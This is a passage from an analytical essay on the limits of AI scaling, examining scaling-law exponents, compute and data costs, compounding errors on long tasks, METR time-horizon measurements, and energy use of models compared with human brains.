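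Very different parameters can therefore describe the same training runs almost equally well, a problem that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect. It matters most for predictions far outside the data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 formula with a newer one. Their errors in distant extrapolation were similar when both were fitted to a full collection of training runs, but the older formula's error was about six times as large when both were fitted to only part of the collection. Estimates from either side that extend these curves by many orders of magnitude are rough.

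### The price of a tenfold cut

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use the exponents to argue that language models cannot become reliable enough for science with any reasonable amount of resources. They compare the models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider a heavy computational burden. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi regard as generous to language models, the same cut takes 10^(1/0.1), or 10¹⁰, times the resources. With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times the computing power.

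The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the whole loss as error. Cutting Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 tenfold would bring it to 0.19, far below the floor of 1.69, which no predictor can beat. The figure of 10²⁰ is therefore for an impossible reduction, and it is little help in estimating what better models would require.

When compute is divided in the best way between parameters and data, the parameter term and the data term of the loss shrink in proportion, and N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.154) with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute, and cutting it tenfold takes about 3 million times. The table compares these results, which we calculated from the published fits.

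| Fit | Floor | Compute exponent | Compute to halve | Compute to cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law, whole loss | none | 0.050 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| 2022 fit, reducible loss | 1.69 | 0.154 | 90 times | 3 million times |
| 2024 refit, reducible loss | 1.82 | 0.178 | 50 times | 400,000 times |

The exponents of 0.050 and 0.154 are less contradictory than they look. If a third of the loss is reducible, cutting that part by 3 percent lowers the total by only 1 percent, so a law fitted to the total will have an exponent about a third as large as one fitted to the reducible part.

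These costs are still high. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At constant prices and under the 2022 fit, halving GPT-4's reducible loss would cost about $9 billion, which the largest companies can afford. Cutting it tenfold would cost about $300 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year. So premise 4 is correct about the direction of costs, and a developer who could only buy more of the same chips and run the same program would soon have to stop.

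How much this matters depends on how far a lower loss improves a model's answers. Coveney and Succi admit that the loss is a "pseudo-metric" rather than a true error, because pushing it as low as possible can make answers worse and because slightly mispredicting a word often does no harm. They think loss would track error more closely in quantitative scientific work, but they give no measurements of how errors in such work change with compute. They also say there is no wall yet, which they define as a point where additional resources make accuracy worse. Their evidence of poor returns includes GPT-4.5, which was much more expensive than its predecessor.

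Other critics predict test scores directly from loss, which causes new problems. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, applies the 2022 law to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam. He projects that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points for models trained with 10²⁵ operations, 3 points at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. But he uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, when it is the exponent for parameters with unlimited text. He also anchors an S-shaped curve to only two models. Scores on any such exam have to flatten as they approach 100 percent, so the shrinking gains may be due more to the exam than to the models.

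### The ImageNet projection for 2025

Neil Thompson and his co-authors made a similar forecast for image recognition in a 2020 paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, and again in the article in IEEE Spectrum. They started from the theoretical result that a statistical model needs at least k² times as much data to cut its error by a factor of k. If the network must grow along with the data, each example also takes k² times as much computation, so the total computation grows at least as k⁴. Cutting the error tenfold would then take at least 10,000 times as much computation.

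In practice, reducing error had taken far more computation. Thompson and colleagues collected results from over 1,000 papers and found that computation had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took more than 500 times the computation. A 2018 network called NASNet-A had half the error of AlexNet but used more than 1,000 times as much computation. Better hardware provided only a sixfold increase, and developers got the rest by using more processors or running them longer.

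They estimated from this trend that reaching the 5 percent ImageNet error they projected for 2025 would take 10²⁸ operations and cost $100 billion. The target was harder than ResNet's 3.6 percent might suggest, because it allows only one guess per image, while the contest allowed five.

Nobody spent the forecast $100 billion on the task. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, reached an error of 9.0 percent, and widely used image models have not improved much on that since. Google trained CoCa for about five days on 2,048 of its own chips, which would cost a cloud customer around $800,000 at list price, excluding earlier experiments. If the ninth power still applied, going from 9 to 5 percent would cost about 200 times as much, roughly $160 million. That is a lot of money for a slightly better image classifier, but about 600 times less than the forecast.

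In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels on ImageNet's test images were wrong. A program that always named the object correctly would therefore have a measured error of about 6 percent. As with text, the measured error had a floor, and it made little sense to project the trend below it.

Thompson and colleagues wrote that the gap between the fourth power and the ninth might leave room for better algorithms, and that researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on the problem. Both happened to some extent. But spending soon passed what they had considered unaffordable. One of their examples was GPT-3, which cost over $4 million. OpenAI discovered a mistake in it but did not retrain it because of the expense. Within three years OpenAI had spent at least 25 times as much on GPT-4.

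### Why the exponents are small

Hoffmann and colleagues noted that simple theories suggest exponents of about 0.5 for both parameters and data. They measured lower values and urged researchers to look for methods that would raise them.

Coveney and Succi suspect that the cause is fat-tailed randomness, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. They argue that networks need this randomness to learn anything interesting, but that it makes errors slow to average out. In their worked example, the fat tails multiply the number of samples needed by 10,000. This factor is constant, so the error still falls with the square root of the sample size, and the example does not explain an exponent of 0.1 or 0.05.

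Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give a more precise explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict the exponent for data from two properties of the text, without fitting anything to the models' learning curves.

One property is how much context helps. The more preceding words a reader knows, the less uncertain the next word is, but each additional word helps less. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the remaining uncertainty above the floor falls roughly as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The other property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance. Its strength falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is now the distance between them. (This β is unrelated to the one in the 2022 formula.)

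A model has to detect these connections in a limited sample. With P tokens of training text, random fluctuations in the measured connections have a size of about P^(−1/2), as ordinary averaging implies. A connection stands out only if it is stronger than the fluctuations, so the model can use context up to a distance of about n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is about (n*)^(−γ), or

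P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives 0.141. They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

On TinyStories, doubling the distance over which the model can use context takes 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much text. But the more distant words add so little that the reducible loss falls by only a fifth. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 136 times as much on Wikipedia. The exponent relating loss to the amount of text is small because distant words are only weakly connected to the next one. Any learner that has to discover such connections by counting them in a sample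 would have this problem.

Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has limits. Their models used only a few tens of tokens of context, and nobody has tested whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens and very long documents. Their exponents are also lower than the 0.28 and 0.37 from the two versions of the Hoffmann fit. The texts differ, and Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their curves without subtracting a floor, which tends to lower the exponent.

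They suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponent for a given text and differ only in the constant factor. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to do much worse, because these would suffer from the curse of dimensionality within the usable context. But they don't rule out undiscovered methods with larger exponents. On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks have already beaten the theory's rate for transformers.

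### Logarithmic returns on a moving curve

Supporters of scaling accept that returns diminish. Altman wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." In *AI's Scale*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) points out that "log" is a major concession. If the relation holds, going from $10 million to $100 million adds as much intelligence as going from $100 million to $1 billion, although the second step costs ten times as much. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so Altman's statement is not a measurement, and he runs a company that depends on investors' confidence in scaling. He meant it optimistically, because he thought the gains were predictable at any level of spending.

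Logarithmic returns still produce steady progress if resources grow exponentially. MacKenzie cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes about three years. Coveney and Succi make a similar but less favourable calculation, in which an exponent of 0.1 means that doubling the data every year would double the information only every ten years.

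Spending cannot grow this fast forever, but the cost of reaching a given loss also falls. Suppose a new training method needs a third of the compute to reach any given loss. This has the same effect in the formula as tripling C, so the reducible loss falls by about 16 percent at every budget. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line moves down but keeps its slope, so the next halving of the reducible loss still takes 90 times the compute.

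Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Chip performance per dollar also improves by about 30 percent a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given loss by a factor of about 3.7 a year. A developer with a constant budget could then halve the reducible loss in about three and a half years. This assumes that the improvements would continue without larger budgets, which is doubtful because researchers need a lot of compute to find and test better methods.

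The eight-month figure may also make progress look smoother than it was. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson, found that most of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. They also found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the switch seems to have changed the slope of the curve as well as its position. If most progress comes from such rare changes, past averages are a poor guide to the next few years.

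Selecting better data can also shift the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and others, who found that careful selection of training examples can beat power-law scaling both in theory and in practice. Most new examples in a random sample repeat what the model has already learned, so picking out the informative ones avoids much of the waste. Identifying those examples is hard, especially when training a general-purpose model.

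Prices for using models have fallen faster than the cost of training them. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on several tests fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of about 50. The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles has also fallen sharply since o3. These prices depend on competition and companies' willingness to accept losses, as well as on efficiency. They also apply to abilities that a leading model already had, so they don't show that the next advance will be cheap. But they are strong evidence against the claim that deep learning works only at prices nobody can pay, because an ability that is expensive at first usually doesn't stay expensive for long.

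### How much text is left

Chips are easier to buy than human writing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field has reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. MacKenzie does not consider this a nuanced claim, but he found that specialists did not dismiss it.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after accounting for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. It also estimated that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if their datasets kept growing at the same rate. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens.

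Under the 2022 formula, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 17 trillion, and developers have already trained models on more than that. Cutting the term tenfold takes about 3,700 times as much text, or over 5,000 trillion tokens, far more than people have written and published. The 2024 refit lowers this requirement to about 760 trillion, which is still more than twice the central estimate of the stock of published human text.

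This is a stronger argument for premise 4 than the figure of 10²⁰. Compute can't fully replace text, because a larger network reduces the parameter term but not the data term. If developers kept to the original method of predicting ever more human writing, they would probably run out of text long before eliminating most of the reducible loss. Using each token better or learning from images, video and other kinds of data could postpone this.

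Another option is to train on text that models have written. One specialist told MacKenzie that AI systems might soon produce useful new training data, which he thought would lead to superintelligence. Coveney and Succi, however, warn that models trained on such text may lose the rare parts of the distribution and accumulate one another's errors.

Maltese, which has only about half a million native speakers, already provides a small test of this risk. Much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation. According to Lonneke van der Plas, who researches the language, a model trained on all the Maltese text online is much worse than one trained on a smaller, carefully chosen part of it.

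## From lower prediction error to longer tasks

Scaling laws estimate how much compute and data a model needs to reach a lower loss, but people use language models to get work done, such as repairing a program or preparing a correct tax return. A small change in how often a model errs at each step can greatly change how much of that work it finishes. Critics and supporters of scaling both use the same formula to argue about this effect.

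### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the critics' version at a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each step is right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then an answer of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. As long as p stays fixed, that probability shrinks exponentially with n. With p = 0.99, an answer of 1,000 steps is right about once in 23,000 attempts.

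But p need not stay fixed. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. When errors are rare, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the feasible length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to defend scaling. To succeed half the time on tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50, 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent. Each increase in accuracy doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, even though the increases shrink from 21 points to 13, 8 and 4, which would look like fading progress on a chart of accuracy.

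This is a good reason not to judge progress by short tests, but lowering the error still takes a lot of compute. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the feasible length would take about 90 times the compute under the 2022 scaling law.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues also tested how models perform on long tasks when the instructions spell out what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors come from failing to carry out the instructions.

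They ran it on seven open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, though the task requires no more knowledge on turn 50 than on turn 1. Each family had at most four sizes, so the researchers did not try to fit a scaling law.

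The models also became less accurate over successive turns, so p was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that a model sees. When they made every earlier answer correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had declined somewhat, apparently because the record was long. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, even in the largest models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. For such models the formula is too optimistic, because an early error makes later ones more likely.

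Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software removes their old reasoning from the record, so they start each turn without it. Hiding older turns also helped ordinary models, but this works only because each total depends on just the previous total and the new number.

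In the last test, the researchers gave each model the whole list of words at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, failed on lists of more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The formula puts GPT-5's error rate at about one in 10,000 steps and Gemini's at one in 540. A short test could hardly distinguish accuracies of 99.99 and 99.8 percent, but here they led to an 18-fold difference in the length of list the models could handle.

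A spreadsheet would add these numbers without error, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read records of failed attempts from three more realistic tests and judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They add that deciding which steps were wrong in such tasks is subjective.

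### Mistakes that get caught

The weakest assumption in LeCun's argument is that any mistake ruins the result. Programmers make many mistakes and still finish programs because they notice and fix most of them.

With p = 0.99, a model has a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a 1,000-step task without an error. If the task is split into 100 blocks of ten steps, the model gets each block right 90 percent of the time. If a perfect checker examines each block and the model redoes the bad ones, the model will almost certainly finish the whole task, taking about 1,106 steps on average, 11 percent more than the original 1,000.

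The checker has to be good, though. If it misses one bad block in ten, the chance of a flawless result drops to about 35 percent. Retrying also probably won't help if the model failed a block because it doesn't know how to do it.

Models often check their own work poorly. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn, one family improved at first but then reached the limit on how much text it could take in. The reasoning models barely improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Asking a model the same question many times and taking the majority answer helped little. A compiler or a set of software tests is more useful because it doesn't miss the same errors the model does. The argument that errors compound is therefore weakest where such checks exist and stronger where nobody can tell until the end that a step went wrong.

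### The reliability ceiling

Checking cannot supply information that the model never received. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this into an upper limit that no model can exceed at any scale. Let X be the input and Y the right output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves:

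R* = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y).

Suppose a baker makes eight kinds of cake and customers order them equally often. The uncertainty about an order is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions would settle it. A customer's note rules out all but two cakes, which leaves 1 bit, so R* is 2/3. This ceiling is a share of uncertainty, not a success rate, because a baker who guesses between the two cakes will be right half the time.

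The proof relies on the fact that processing an input cannot add information about the answer. It therefore applies to every kind of model, and to a person who sees only the same input.

Majumdar divides tasks into three types. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, the input determines the answer, so the ceiling is 1. (Programs that do the same job count as one answer.) For a medical diagnosis or a vague request for software, the ceiling is lower, but more tests or a follow-up question can raise it to 1. For creative writing and open-ended advice, part of the uncertainty is a matter of taste, and more context can't remove it. Looking up documents, using tools and giving examples all help by adding information to the input.

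He finds some support in published test scores. The best models' scores cluster well below the maximum on most writing tests, but where they cluster on mathematics tests, they are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but unreliable grading or a weakness that all current models share could produce the same pattern.

Majumdar also proves that the chance of an acceptable output falls exponentially with length. His proof is more general than LeCun's argument because it doesn't require errors to be independent, but it has the same weakness. It assumes that every step carries at least some minimum risk of a serious error and that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. In Majumdar's model, a checker that corrects the text along the way slows the decline. He expects this to work better for code, where most errors break something nearby, than for a poem, whose quality depends on the whole.

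The ceiling gives critics little support. The uncertainty H(Y | X) is the floor in the scaling laws, so a model that reached it on every task would do as well as anything could with that input.

### What the impossibility proofs forbid

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods fluently, is mathematically inevitable.

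Their first proof uses a method called diagonalisation. They put all the models of some family in one list and all possible questions in another, then define a set of "true" answers that contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. Every model in the family is therefore wrong about at least one question.

This proof starts with a list of models, then defines the correct answers solely to contradict them. It therefore doesn't apply to a subject whose answers are already settled, such as multiplication. A program can also compute the proof's answers, so some program outside the list gets every question right.

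A further theorem states that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions. The printed proof mistakenly assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it guarantees only one failure per model. The theorem still holds, because going through the models in the order 1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3; and so on fixes the proof. But infinitely many failures can be extremely rare. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers.

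Mohsin and colleagues also use Turing's result about whether programs stop to show that any model that always answers yes or no to this question must be wrong in infinitely many cases. No software can therefore detect endless loops perfectly, whether or not it was trained on data, but a model that can answer "I don't know" doesn't have to give a wrong answer. Another of their theorems shows that the number of examples needed to learn arbitrary facts with no pattern grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. As with the telephone directory, a model with a search tool can look these facts up.

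Majumdar objects that such proofs show that failure must happen, but not how much of it to expect on a given task. They rule out a model that is right about everything anyone could ask, but not one that is always right about some well-defined subject, or one that errs very rarely on the questions people actually have.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks real models can complete by how long those tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals first attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon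 is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

The table's figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

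| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Lower pretraining loss alone probably cannot explain this. At the recent growth rates of training budgets and efficiency, effective compute takes about 21 months to grow 90-fold, which would double the horizon only once under the compounding formula. The comparison is rough, because the loss averages over all text and may not track programming errors. Still, it suggests that much of the gain came from other sources, such as reasoning before answering, training with automatic checkers, and catching mistakes along the way.

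The latest values are very uncertain, and David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy." The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Rein's colleague Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test suite contains few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. When a model solves nearly every task, there are also few failures from which to estimate its limit.

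Choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent 50 percent horizons, lowering some of them by up to 20 percent. Since May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The broad trend is better supported. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals.

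In November 2026, METR published a new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is secondhand, but other coverage also reports that the exponential trend has continued.

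### Success half the time

A model that fails half the time is not reliable in the ordinary sense, so METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original test suite, but an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes.

For any constant error rate, the compounding formula predicts that the 50 percent length is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80 percent length. For GPT-5 the ratio was 5.5. Tasks of equal length evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random, few tasks would fall into the first two groups.

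METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but that trend can start from a very low level. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two published points to 99 percent gives a horizon of about half a minute. This estimate is unreliable because it lies far from the data, but it shows that a two-hour horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right every time.

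Whether a 50 percent success rate is useful depends on how hard it is to check the model's work. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours and she can check a model's attempt in 30 minutes. If half the attempts fail and she redoes those herself, she spends an average of two and a half hours per task instead of four. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five, and she would do better without the model. If nobody notices a failure until it has done damage, as with a faulty medical device, the average time saved is the wrong measure of usefulness.

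### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs are messier. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. The human times are also for someone new to the project, who needs longer than an experienced colleague.

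OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Progress was fast, but it started from a much lower level than the benchmark suggests.

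These figures are another test of the compounding formula. Doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, so a rate of 46 percent should fall to 21 percent, but it fell only to 35 percent. On short tasks, the formula overestimates success. If agents succeed 46 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours, they should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of around 50 minutes. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes, even after adjusting it upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The kind of work seems to matter as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for the systems that run its models.

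Naam estimates the 80 percent horizon at Google at about nine minutes. Benchmark-based projections for current models are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, and he concludes that they are badly misleading about real work. Some of the gap is due to differences in whose working time is measured. By one estimate he cites, an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would still leave a factor of three or four. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend.

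Results on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update suggest a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful.

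## Energy and data: the comparison with human cognition

People are still better at this kind of open-ended work, and their brains run on about 20 watts. Coveney and Succi write that language models draw gigawatts, about a hundred million times as much power as a brain. Voss's figure of 20 gigawatts makes the ratio a billion. Premise 5 rests on this difference in power and on the difference between the number of words a child hears and the number a model reads.

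### One gigawatt and many users

A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million human brains at 20 watts each, but it may serve millions of people. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the power used by all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, and the number of weekly ChatGPT users at roughly a billion. Thirty gigawatts shared among a billion people would be 30 watts each, though this is only an illustration, since the total also covers training and many other services. By comparison, the brains of eight billion people together use about 160 gigawatts.

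A useful comparison between humans and deep learning systems has them do the same work. Learning and using what was learned both take energy, so we can compare the energy for each separately and then combine the results.

### Raising a person and training a model

A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The whole body runs at about 100 watts and uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours over the same period. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses the whole-body figure to estimate the energy required for learning, because the whole body may help gather the information.

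Companies rarely publish how much energy they use to train AI models. *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* gives an estimate of 1.3 gigawatt-hours for GPT-3. People often cite 50 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4, but OpenAI has not confirmed that figure. Epoch AI estimates 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Its researchers multiplied 246 million H100 chip-hours by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, doubled the result to cover other hardware, and added a fifth for cooling and power conversion. They also assumed that the equipment ran at three-quarters of its maximum power on average. The number of chip-hours is the weak point because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

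| Model | Estimated training energy | Equivalent number of brains for 20 years | Equivalent number of bodies for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.3 GWh | 370 | 74 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50 GWh | 14,000 | 2,900 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | 88,000 | 18,000 |

These estimates cover only the final training run. At the three AI companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures, final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. If xAI was similar, developing Grok 4 took at least four times as much energy as the table shows.

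Sam Altman objected to this kind of comparison at an event in India on 20 February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026), he said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived. One critic calculated that 20 years of food amounts to about 17,000 kilowatt-hours, so training GPT-4 took as much energy as raising 3,000 people. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, rejected the comparison itself. HWSW's *Altman* quotes him as saying that he did not want to hear a technology equated with a human being. This moral objection is reasonable, since nobody raises children to get answers from them, but it doesn't change the calculation, in which people clearly need less energy when only training is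 counted.

The size of the advantage still depends on what we count as the energy of a life. An average American uses about 81,000 kilowatt-hours a year for everything, including heating, transport and industry. Over 20 years that is about 1.6 gigawatt-hours, so training Grok 4 used as much energy as 190 American upbringings. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the American total includes the fuel lost in generating electricity. The ratio for a single training run therefore ranges from 190 to 88,000, far below 50 million.

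### Energy per answer

Altman thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer the same question, and said AI had "probably" caught up on that measure. Better data now exist to check this. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use per task and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the data centre. His central value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app in 2025, and five independent estimates for ordinary chat services are within a factor of 1.8 of one another.

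The table shows how long a person could work on the same energy.

| Task | Energy used by AI | Brain at 20 W | Body at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

If the person needs longer than this, the model uses less energy. Typing a 300-word answer at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, in which the brain uses 2.5 watt-hours and the whole body 12.5. Altman's claim is therefore right for short written answers, which take a person between 7 and 37 times as much energy as the model.

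For coding agents, the comparison depends on the task. An agent calls the model many times, and each time the model reads a growing record of the work so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that such workflows have raised the median prompt length from around 1,000 tokens to 68,000. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours to do an engineer's day of work uses about as much energy as her brain would. If it fails half the time and has to try again, it uses twice as much. Bahi calls the agent figures the least certain in his database. They come from two people's usage logs and from assumptions about the energy used to re-read stored text, because no company discloses that energy use. His value for reasoning answers is also weak, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study.

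### The advantage of serving many people at once

Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy that brains and language models use per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules a word. Using published measurements of 12 language models on modern chips, he found that the models used less. He counts the brain's full power, even though the brain does much more than produce speech, because a person can't switch the rest off.

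This result depends on batching, in which a chip works on requests from many users together. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve everyone in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token roughly as

m + k/b,

where k is the energy of the shared fetch, m is the energy that each user's token adds, and b is the number of users. If m is 1 and k is 30, in any unit, a token costs 31 for a single user and 2 for each of 30 users.

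Brains are efficient without batching. A robot that has to react immediately to its surroundings cannot wait for its request to be batched with 29 others, so the energy comparison is much less favourable to AI in that case. Agents that work through a task one step at a time have a similar problem. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a sequential agent workload used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, though part of the difference may come from long prompts and waiting for other programs to run.

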